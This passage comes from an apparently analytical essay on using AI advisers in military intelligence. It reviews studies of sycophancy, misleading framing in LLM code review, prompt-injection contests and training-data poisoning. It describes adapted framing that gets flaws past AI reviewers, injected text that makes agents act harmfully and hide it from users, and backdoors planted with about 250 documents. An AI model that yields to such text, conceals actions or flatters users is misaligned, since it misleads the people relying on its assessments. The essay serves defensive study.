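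Human ratings are probably not the whole explanation, because two of the models Wang and colleagues tested, OPT and Pythia, were never trained on them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested the role of approval more directly by telling four recent models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief moved the answers by about the same amount either way. So the models were not agreeing just because the user would see the answer, although training on ratings could still have left a habit of agreeing that persists when the user won't see it.

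### Has the tendency fallen?

Shapira and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on a harder successor to MMLU. When a user suggested a different answer, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. These rates include both corrections and new errors, because in half the questions the model had started with a wrong answer and the user suggested the right one. Even so, the gap is large for two models from the same developer and generation.

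Anthropic, which developed Sonnet 5, gave a more favorable account of the model. In its June 2026 system card (a report on the model's testing before release), it wrote that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests discouraging replies. The two results don't contradict each other. Anthropic compared the model with its predecessor, and Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that yielding on facts shares a mechanism with flattering a user's work or validating their moral views, so a model could improve on one of these and not on another.

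Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a developer's standing instructions to assert something false when it judges the harm to be low. Such instructions differ from a user's opinion, but they are relevant here because the organisation that deploys an adviser writes them.

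Anthropic has also run an automatic classifier over real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of them (quoted in Willison, 2026). The figure was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, where there is seldom an answer to look up. These percentages are not comparable with 63.7%, because the users were not all wrong and were not all stating an opinion.

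In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao also gave wrong answers that matched the user's mistaken belief. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not reliably prevent this, including in the uncertain cases that matter most to an intelligence staff. With reasoning switched on, Qwen moved to the user's wrong answer in 56.1% of the cases where it had at first been uncertain, and Doubao in 39.8%.

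Some newer models side with their users less than others do, and one developer reports progress from one model to the next. But no common test has been repeated over the years to show whether the tendency has declined across models in general.

#### A test on management decisions

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) used tasks closer to staff work in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*. They wrote 30 business scenarios with deliberate ambiguities, such as conflicting objectives or undefined terms, and added flawed instructions to three of them. One instruction defined "broad market adoption" of a global product as 100 users in the first month. Another required a company to move half its customers from bottles to tubes without selling fewer bottles. The third told the model to invent the cause of an incident.

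GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 all accepted an absurd sales target, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged it. Claude and Gemini objected to an impossible instruction about bottles, while GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to redefine the goals so that it could comply. Every model except DeepSeek refused to invent a cause. These results are largely anecdotal and a weak basis for ranking the models, because there was only one scenario for each kind of flaw. The test also measured obedience, not just agreement, since the flaws came as instructions.

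Gemini identified 95.6% of the ambiguities, the most of the four models, but still accepted the sales target. Its ability to find problems in a brief did not guarantee that it would object to a bad one.

The researchers had Gemini answer all 30 scenarios before and after human experts cleared up the ambiguities. On a five-point scale, the answers' compliance with the stated constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53. Their apparent readiness for action barely changed, so a manager could not have told from the practical tone of a plan whether it rested on guesswork. (The scores came from Claude. Its ratings tracked those of 16 managers well overall, but not significantly on readiness for action, where nearly everything scored highly.)

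### When a change of answer is justified

These tests count a move towards the user's opinion as a fault, but that opinion can be real evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI system at the river puts the chance of a northern attack at 50%, and that the officer consulting it expects one and is right about such things 70% of the time. The officer's opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, and the system's estimate should rise to 70%. If it rises to 90%, the last 20 points are sycophancy. If the officer formed the opinion by reading the same reports as the system, it adds little evidence and the estimate should hardly move.

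A model has more reason to defer to its user when it is unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore relates a model's conformity to its uncertainty, whereas some earlier researchers treated any backing away from a first answer as sycophancy.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, found a way to separate the two. They asked models for probabilities in three versions of the same question. The first contained no opinion. In the second, someone with a common first name believed that a particular outcome would occur. In the third, the user believed it. The change from the first version to the second shows how much weight the model gives to an opinion as such. Any further change in the third version happens only because the opinion is the user's, and this is what the researchers count as sycophancy:

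user effect = log-odds when the user holds the opinion − log-odds when a third party holds it

The questions had no certain answers. They were about how a negotiation or argument would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find a behaviour acceptable. The last column below shows how much the user effect would change an estimate of 50%.

| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion | Further shift when it is the user's | A 50% estimate becomes |
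|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

The user effect was statistically significant in every model but small in the two commercial ones. About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift appeared even when a stranger held the opinion. An ordinary before-and-after test would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy.

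BASIL's second measure asks whether a model's estimates are consistent with one another. The researchers had each model state how likely an outcome X was to begin with, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate that the model ought to reach:

P(X|E) = P(E|X) P(X) / [P(E|X) P(X) + P(E|not X) P(not X)]

When GPT-4o mini's estimate was already too high, adding the user's opinion increased its typical error by about ten percentage points. When the estimate was too low, the opinion reduced the error by about as much. The direction of these results is almost a matter of arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high must make it worse. Still, they show that a sycophantic model can be right by accident. The formula also leaves the opinion out, so only the comparison with a third party gives a model credit for treating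 an opinion as evidence.

Even that comparison may be too harsh, because a model might reasonably trust a user who knows the situation more than a stranger identified only by first name. This doesn't justify the behavior of the small models in Wang and colleagues' test, whose agreement changed by at most 4.4 percentage points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor. The newer models that Shapira and colleagues tested were more discriminating, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a source described as trustworthy backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

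Opus 5 resisted users well, but it adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of those suggestions were correct. Shapira and colleagues then took two small open models, each with billions of weights, and set to zero the 1,000 weights in each that most supported sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. An adviser that resists a mistaken officer may also reject the one good report from the south.

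### When the documents disagree

An AI adviser that uses retrieval can be influenced by the user's prior belief and by the answer its training inclines it to give. Models also show some confirmation bias of their own. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models guess the hidden rule behind a sequence of three numbers by proposing further sequences. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess instead of ones that might refute it. *DERELAB* (2026) reports that, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, models were biased towards existing conclusions when new evidence conflicted with them.

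Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models documents on both sides of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, with about nine documents per question. The user expressed no opinion. Reading the documents changed the answer in only 10% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. When every document opposed a model's original answer, the model changed it about two-thirds of the time. Paraphrases of a single document changed answers somewhat more often than the same number of distinct documents did. Earlier documents also had more influence than later ones.

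The evidence for Naphade's conclusion that larger models stick more closely to what they learned in training is weaker than it looks. Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities reportedly shifted by an average of only 0.0074 after it read the documents, but that is almost exactly the difference between its average answers before and after, in which rises and falls cancel out. The study's own fitted curve gives a shift of about 0.12 for a model of that size and 0.18 for one one-seventieth as large, so the shift declines only gently as models grow.

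The models were also poor at explaining their answers. When asked which document had most influenced its answer, Llama 3.1 70B picked the right one 26% of the time. An officer who asks an AI adviser what its assessment is based on has little reason to trust the reply.

Tests of this kind can bring in the user's opinion by accident. *MillStone* (2025) criticises earlier work on conflicting evidence for using leading questions, which may strongly bias the answers. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, made the leading question part of the experiment. They took health questions with known answers and worded each one in three ways: leaning towards the truth, neutral, or leaning towards the falsehood. They then varied the documents. GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer to general health questions this often:

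| Document supplied | Question leans true | Neutral | Question leans false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| One helpful | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| One harmful | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

The document affected the score more than the user's lean did. Replacing a helpful document with a harmful one lowered the score by about 60 percentage points when the question was neutral, while reversing the user's lean lowered it by 18 points with a harmful document and 4 with a helpful one. Scores were lowest when the user leaned towards the falsehood and the document supported it, a combination that resembles the case at the river. GPT-5 showed the same pattern with a harmful document, but Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly responded to the user's lean. The figures without documents are rough because they come from few questions.

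GPT-4.1 was the only model that Amirshahi and colleagues tested with documents on both sides of a question. The user's lean still affected its answers, which is some direct evidence that a model reading mixed documents favours what the user already thinks. When the question leaned towards the truth, adding one helpful document to one of the most misleading kind raised accuracy from 1.7% to about 40%. The order of the two documents made little difference, unlike in Naphade's larger sets. The user's opinion can affect answers most when the evidence is more evenly mixed. When eight of ten passages were helpful, accuracy stayed close to 100% whichever way the user leaned, and when eight were of the most misleading kind, it fell almost to zero on general health questions, whichever way the user leaned.

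None of these researchers gave a model a file of contradictory intelligence reports. Most tests of sycophancy use personal advice or quiz questions, and a model may have learned the answers to quiz questions in training, which seems to offer some protection. When given a harmful document and a neutral question, GPT-4.1 was right 70% of the time about COVID-19 but only 38% of the time about general health. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it harder on the pandemic. A model asked where an enemy will cross a river next week would lack this protection, because it could not have learned the answer in training.

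## Experiments in which outside text tells the model what to expect

An enemy may be able to write the words that accompany the evidence, even though it can't type the officer's question. For example, a photograph of lorries near the river might arrive with a caption calling them a supply convoy. This is called framing, which means adding a description that suggests how to read the evidence without changing the evidence itself.

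The closest public experiments come from software. Many programming teams have a language model review proposed code changes for security flaws. The model usually reads both the code, which is the evidence, and the submitter's description of what the change does and why, which is the framing. A submitter who wants to get a flaw past the reviewer has a reason to write a misleading description.

Code review is easier than the staff's problem at the river, because the reviewer can see much of the evidence. A flaw is either in the code or not, and researchers can check the model's answer against a known repair. The staff has only fragments of evidence about a decision the enemy may not yet have made. A model that resists framing in code review may therefore not resist it in intelligence work.

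The expectation also comes from someone other than the user. Someone who uses a model to review submissions normally wants it to find flaws and has no opinion about where they are, so a model that takes the submitter's word is being gullible rather than sycophantic. In the river example, the officer's belief and the enemy's report would support each other, but most of these experiments test only the effect of the outsider's text.

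### Fewer alarms or worse judgement?

For *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (2026), Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 247 files with known security flaws from open-source projects and 250 repaired files. More than half the repairs changed five lines or fewer, in files with a median length of 707 lines. Each of six models reviewed all 497 files under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One framing was neutral, two suggested weakly or strongly that the file contained a flaw, and two suggested that it didn't.

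The strongest reassurance described the file as free of the type of flaw in question. With that framing, the number of flawed files GPT-4o-mini detected fell from 240 (97.2%) to nine (3.6%). Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell by only 6.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

In this part of the study, the reassurance was in the question itself, where a user's opinion would normally be, so this part is closer to a test of sycophancy than of an enemy's caption.

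GPT-4o-mini's result looks like a collapse in ability, but the model had been flagging almost everything. Under neutral wording, five of the six models also flagged at least 88% of the repaired files. (Claude 3.5 Haiku, the exception, flagged 68.4%.) The likelihood ratio shows how little GPT-4o-mini's alarms were worth to begin with:

LR of an alarm = share of flawed files flagged / share of repaired files flagged ≤ 97.2% / 88% ≈ 1.1

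Framing may have changed how readily the models reported flaws more than how well they could tell flawed code from repaired code. Similarly, a sentry who shouts all night will detect nearly every intruder, and telling him that the sector is quiet may stop the shouting without affecting his eyesight.

The explanations given with the alarms support this reading for the two newest models. Mitropoulos and colleagues checked whether each alarm named the real flaw. Their figures imply that Opus 4.5 named it in about 52% of flawed files under neutral wording and 55% under the strongest reassurance. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 41% and 44%. The reassurance seems to have mainly removed alarms about the wrong thing. This can't account for GPT-4o-mini's poor result, because it raised only nine alarms and so found at most nine of the 247 flaws.

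The researchers examined 240 of the alarms on repaired files and found that a quarter concerned real bugs other than the one the repair had fixed. For Opus 4.5, the share was more than half. The 88% figure therefore overstates how often the models were wrong.

Telling the models that a file contained a flaw had little effect on most of their verdicts on repaired files. The models already flagged nearly everything, so they couldn't flag much more, and the result doesn't show that models are easier to reassure than to alarm. Newer models still raise too many alarms, though fewer than these did. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), four models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged between 60% and 69% of all samples, and false-alarm rates ranged from 15% to 46%.

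The distinction between willingness and ability offers limited comfort to a staff waiting for a warning, because an adviser that has become less willing to raise an alarm may also fail to warn of the real attack.

### Removing the description

Mitropoulos and colleagues then put misleading framing in the submitter's own text and tested two commercial review systems, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on 33 known flaws. Crude attempts failed or raised suspicion, but adapted ones got past review in 32 cases.

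Their defence was to remove the submitter's text before the review. The table shows how many flawed changes each system failed to reject.

| What the system read with the code | Claude Code (17 flaws) | CodeRabbit (16 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | 1 | 3 |
| Adapted misleading text | 17 | 15 |
| Same text, main description removed | 5 | 11 |
| Same text, description, notes and comments removed | 1 | 3 |

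The short notes attached to a change and the comments inside the code could contain the same misleading account as the main description, so removing the description alone was not enough. After the researchers removed all three, the systems missed only the four flaws they had also missed with a neutral description. Three of these misses came from a fault in CodeRabbit's software. The fourth flaw mattered only in a configuration that the project doesn't recommend.

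Removing the description works as a defence because code does the same thing without it. Similarly, a model can examine a satellite image without its caption, and an officer can ask a question without stating an opinion. But an agent's report is entirely someone's description, so removing it would leave nothing to assess.

The researchers did not test the misleading text on human reviewers, though they expect it would have made people suspicious. Their results show that framing can mislead an AI reviewer, but not that it misleads AI reviewers more often than human ones.

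### Why other studies found different effects

Three other studies from 2026 also kept the code fixed and changed the text around it. One found large effects on nearly every model, another found that the effect depends on what the text claims, and the third found no significant effect. The studies used different kinds of text and measured different things.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, varied what models were told about the code author's reputation, the purpose of the review and the result of an earlier analysis. They tested eight models on 870 C and C++ functions, half of them flawed, and on flawed code in Python and Java. The stated purpose mattered most. The average gap in detection between reassuring and alarming versions, as a share of the detection rate with neutral wording, was 33.2% for the stated purpose, 23.5% for an earlier result and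 18.4% for the author's reputation.

Correct alarms and false alarms rose and fell together, which the researchers compare to turning a volume knob. For each percentage point that a change of context added to detection, it added about 0.99 points to the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that were correct stayed between 49% and 55%. Since half the functions were flawed, that share converts directly into a likelihood ratio:

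LR of an alarm = share of alarms that are correct / share that are false

The result is between about 0.96 and 1.2, so the alarms carried very little information in any context. The same pattern appeared with the repaired files in the earlier experiment.

Attributing sound code to a junior programmer led to more false alarms. A change of verdict could be reasonable if the context carried real information, and a junior programmer's work may deserve a closer look. But Shahriar and colleagues point out that looking more closely at sound code should not produce more false alarms. Some verdicts also became correct for the wrong reason. When the prompt attributed flawed functions to an eminent security engineer, GPT-5.2 flagged nine that it had previously cleared, but it clearly identified the real flaw in only two of them.

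That reaction was also the opposite of what one might expect, since an eminent author should be reassuring. GPT-5.2 similarly found fewer flaws when the prompt said that an earlier analysis had judged the code vulnerable. The researchers could not explain these reversals. An opponent who doesn't know which model a staff uses could therefore push it in the opposite direction from the one intended.

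Context had more influence when the flaw was hard to see. The author's reputation shifted the detection rate by an average of 17 points for flaws that require following a program's logic, and by about 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern. If the same holds outside software, framing would influence judgments about an enemy's intentions more than judgments about most other subjects.

#### Assurances and alarms

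In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others a false warning that an existing check was missing. They compared each kind with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a false claim from the effect of having notes at all. The whole study covered eleven model configurations and 16,572 reviews.

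False assurances lowered one DeepSeek model's detection of flawed functions from 75% to 64%. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

To compare models that differ in how readily they flag code, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

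asymmetry = increase in "safe" verdicts under false assurances − increase in "vulnerable" verdicts under false alarms

Both increases are measured relative to true notes. If false notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code, the two increases should be about equal and the asymmetry close to zero. Across seven models that the researchers had not used to develop the measure, the asymmetry averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and six of the seven showed it. Its size still depends partly on how much room a model's usual behavior leaves for change in each direction.

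This qualifies the volume-knob result. The model can't tell from the code whether its author is eminent, so a claim about reputation can only make it more or less suspicious. But it can verify a claim that line 12 contains a safety check by reading line 12. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could usually spot a false assurance but often hadn't checked until asked, much as the Israelis in 1973 accepted an exercise as the explanation and stopped searching for another.

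In the river case, a report that the southern bank is empty is an assurance, and a report of boats there is an alarm. If an AI adviser treated these reports as the models treated notes about code, it would examine the alarm more closely, although the enemy would want to plant the assurance. No one has shown that the pattern extends to reports like these, and it varies even in tests on code. False assurances seemed to have no effect on Alibaba's qwen-plus on the first set of functions, but they lowered its detection rate by 11 points on a later set.

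#### The benchmark that found no effect

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, put misleading comments in 100 flawed code samples. Some falsely stated that security staff had already approved the code. Compared with the same code without comments, detection rates across eight models ranged from about 4 percentage points lower to 5 points higher, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Five of the models were commercial, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

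The samples were easier to check than real software. Thornton wrote them for the test, most were 15 to 60 lines long, and each had a single flaw that conventional tools could detect. The commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws without any comments. But the ease of the samples can't fully explain why the comments had no significant effect, because the three open models missed 28% to 47% of the flaws and weren't significantly affected either.

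Thornton's comments were also fixed in advance, so they most resemble the crude attempts that failed in the study by Mitropoulos and colleagues. The two studies agree about such attempts, and their results on strong models are also closer than their headlines suggest. Detection fell by one point in Opus 4.6 and by a non-significant 6.9 points in Opus 4.5. But a comment may be easier to disregard than an official-looking result. In tests by Shahriar and colleagues, a statement that an automated analysis had marked the code safe lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection by about 12 points.

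Thornton's benchmark could have missed a small effect. He calculated that a comment that caused five extra misses in 100 samples and no extra detections would give p = 0.063, just above the usual threshold for significance. The benchmark also included no code without flaws, so he could not measure false alarms or see whether the comments changed the models' general willingness to flag code.

He does record 28 individual cases in which a model missed a flaw after reading a misleading comment. In 14 of them, commercial models under the standard instructions missed flaws that they had found without comments. But with comments, those models also found 13 flaws that they had missed without them. Each model reviewed each version only once, so most of those misses may be ordinary variation between runs.

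Thornton suggests that models resist misleading text better when a task has an answer they can verify. He contrasts code review with scientific peer review, where another researcher found that simple hidden instructions strongly biased AI reviewers. If he is right, his reassuring result applies least to questions whose answers a model can't verify, such as what an enemy intends.

### Warning the model, or checking the claim

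Telling a model to distrust the surrounding text is easier than removing it, but the results vary between models. Shahriar and colleagues combined several kinds of misleading context and counted how many previously detected flaws each model then missed. An explicit warning reduced the share missed from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 33% to 9% for GPT-5.2, but increased it from 16% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even with the warning, all five open models missed at least 39%.

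Liu and Gao at first found that presenting the tool's assurances as claims to verify raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 18 points when the assurances were false. On a fresh set of functions, the gain was only about 8 points and could have been chance. Removing the assurances did not help when they were false, and it lowered detection by 10 points when they were true.

A separate check worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code, then reviewed the function with a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On new functions with false assurances, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66%, without lowering it when the notes were true. The rise for qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, was not statistically significant.

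Thornton got his best results by giving the models findings from conventional analysis tools to verify, which raised detection to 96.9%. These findings were unusually good, because he had already confirmed that such tools could detect every flaw in his benchmark. In Liu and Gao's tests, showing the models all of the analyser's true notes improved accuracy by only about two points.

Both kinds of check rely on code that the reviewer can inspect directly. An AI adviser that doubts a report that the southern bank is empty can only compare it with other reports, some of which the enemy may also have written.

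## Laboratory evidence on prompt injection and data poisoning

In the code-review experiments, the model had the misleading text from the start, but an enemy would first have to get it there. Security researchers have tested prompt injection on a far larger scale than framing, because companies now let models read email, browse the web and make purchases. The results provide a good deal of evidence about what an outsider's text can make a system do once the system reads it, less about how easily an outsider can get the text in, and very little about users who already believe something false.

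### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a name, and the database executes it. Engineers found a proper remedy, which is to send the program's own command separately from what the user typed, so that the database never executes the user's text.

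David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data. A model processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and nothing in its design marks some tokens as instructions and others as evidence. Developers can label outside material or train the model to prioritize their own instructions, but the model then has only a learned tendency to treat the two differently.

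His example is a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider lacks.

A successful prompt injection does not depend on what the user believes. If an outsider can use inserted text to control the assessment at the river, they can make it "south" as easily as "north". Sycophancy and prompt injection could give the officer the same wrong assessment, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

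### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants competed for prizes by attacking 22 live models, making about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, meaning that the model broke a policy it was supposed to follow, for instance by revealing confidential information. Attacks placed in third-party material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for those addressed directly to the model. An enemy who cannot address the adviser directly would have to use third-party material, where attacks succeeded more often. The combined success rate was 12.7%, much higher than the 3.4% implied by 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, so the two figures must count attempts differently. With a selected set of attacks and ten tries, success rates approached 100% for most models.

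*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest with a stricter test. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use tools such as email or a command line. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. The 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

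The concealment results help indicate whether a user would rely on the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its message passed the test for concealment. Opus 4.5 took the action far less often, and when it did, its message passed about a quarter of the time. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Omissions like this would matter to an intelligence staff too, because readers can't easily notice what a summary leaves out.

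The 44 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Not knowing which model a staff uses therefore seems to hinder an attacker less with prompt injection than with framing.

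A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with the rate of successful attacks, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

The contest rules favoured attackers, who saw the conversation in advance, knew which action they had to cause, and were guaranteed a place for their text. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to this kind of attack, but add that even a low rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside items a day. In terms of the four links, the organisers supplied the opponent's knowledge and access, then tested whether the material could control what the agent did. Controlling an agent's actions goes further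 than making a belief look better supported than it is, but the contest did not test whether anyone's belief grew stronger.

### How many tries the attacker gets

Published attack success rates for the same model can differ by a factor of more than 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that also ran the 2026 competition. The table combines these results with the competition's figures.

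| What counted for Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Each attempt in the competition | 0.5% |
| Each rerun of an attack that had already beaten some model | 2.5% |
| A single "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 10 such attacks | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35.1% |
| At least one success in 100 such attacks | 63% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

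P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 38%, close to the measured 33.6%. For 100 attempts it would be 99%, well above the measured 63%. The likely reason for this gap is that some situations are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed many times in one of them will probably keep failing.

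The success of an attack also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reported that an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

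An enemy would rarely get 200 tries under these conditions. The contestants could adjust after seeing each reply, whereas a deceiver usually has to guess whether the target has noticed, as the Allied planners did over Norway. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so defenders who keep good logs may spot the early failures.

### System cards in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. It contains about 1,800 attacks collected from the competitions, and an attack succeeds if the injected text causes a harmful action such as stealing data or moving money. Anthropic reports that, given 15 attempts per scenario, the chance of at least one success was 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1's predecessor, Fable 5, had scored 6.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)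 gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so the comparison between companies is rough, but the improvement within each company is clearer.

OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI system it trained to attack them. Here the company counts individual queries instead of giving the attacker several chances. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in third-party material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the older model failed against 3.77% of these hidden attacks and about 0.05% of direct ones, so hidden attacks again succeeded more often. These rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a real breach.

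Tests that use a fixed set of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic warns that a model may resist those attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones, and it reports much worse results against an attacker that adapts. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. An attempt succeeded if the system followed an injected instruction. A strengthened version of this attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With extra filters, it succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, but still at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive and uses it to stress-test the system, not to predict what real attackers will achieve.

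In the test without extra filters, all the successful injections worked on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that receives requests Fable 5.1's safeguards flag as possible hacking. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injected instructions. A military AI adviser will also have several components, so testing only its main model may miss the weakest one.

Injection scores are also a poor guide to sycophancy. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, Opus 5 gave way to users far less often than Sonnet 5. But with both models using extended reasoning, the strengthened attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its injection attempts on Opus 5 and only 19.47% on Sonnet 5. Some of the successes against Opus 5 came through an older model, but others were against Opus 5 itself. When the models operated a computer through its screen, the order reversed, with rates of 0.18% for Opus 5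 and 2.25% for Sonnet 5. A staff that chose its adviser by the first of these injection scores could end up with Sonnet 5, the model more inclined to agree with it.

### Poisoned training data

An outsider can also attack a model through its training data, though this takes longer. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, and developers collect so much that a few planted documents might seem too few to have an effect.

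*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size tested. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The training sets grew with the models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If poisoning required a fixed share of the data, the largest set would have needed more than 40 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

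The poisoned documents taught the models a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish when a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. Researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor. Unlike sycophancy, it does not depend on what the user believes. The researchers also found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to an organisation's work.

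The study shows that an opponent may need to get only a small amount of material in, which is the second link. The researchers put the 250 documents into the training data themselves, so the study doesn't show how an outsider would get them past a developer's selection and filtering. It also doesn't show that 250 documents could change a model's judgement. A rare phrase appears in little other training data, so a few examples can determine how the model responds to it. A claim about how a particular army fights would have to compete with everything else in the training data about that army, and might need far more documents to have any effect. The largest model in the study was also small by current commercial standards.

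*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, warns that someone could poison a model's training data and exploit it years later. (OODA stands for "observe, orient, decide, act", a model of decision-making in combat.) An attacker working that far ahead can't know what a military staff will believe about a particular river crossing, but could more easily anticipate a long-standing assumption, like Israel's confidence before 1973 that Egypt was not ready for war.

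### Poisoned documents

An attack through retrieval is faster, because a system can look up a document soon after someone adds it to the store. For the attack to work, the search software must choose that document from everything else in the store, and the model must then give it weight in the answer.

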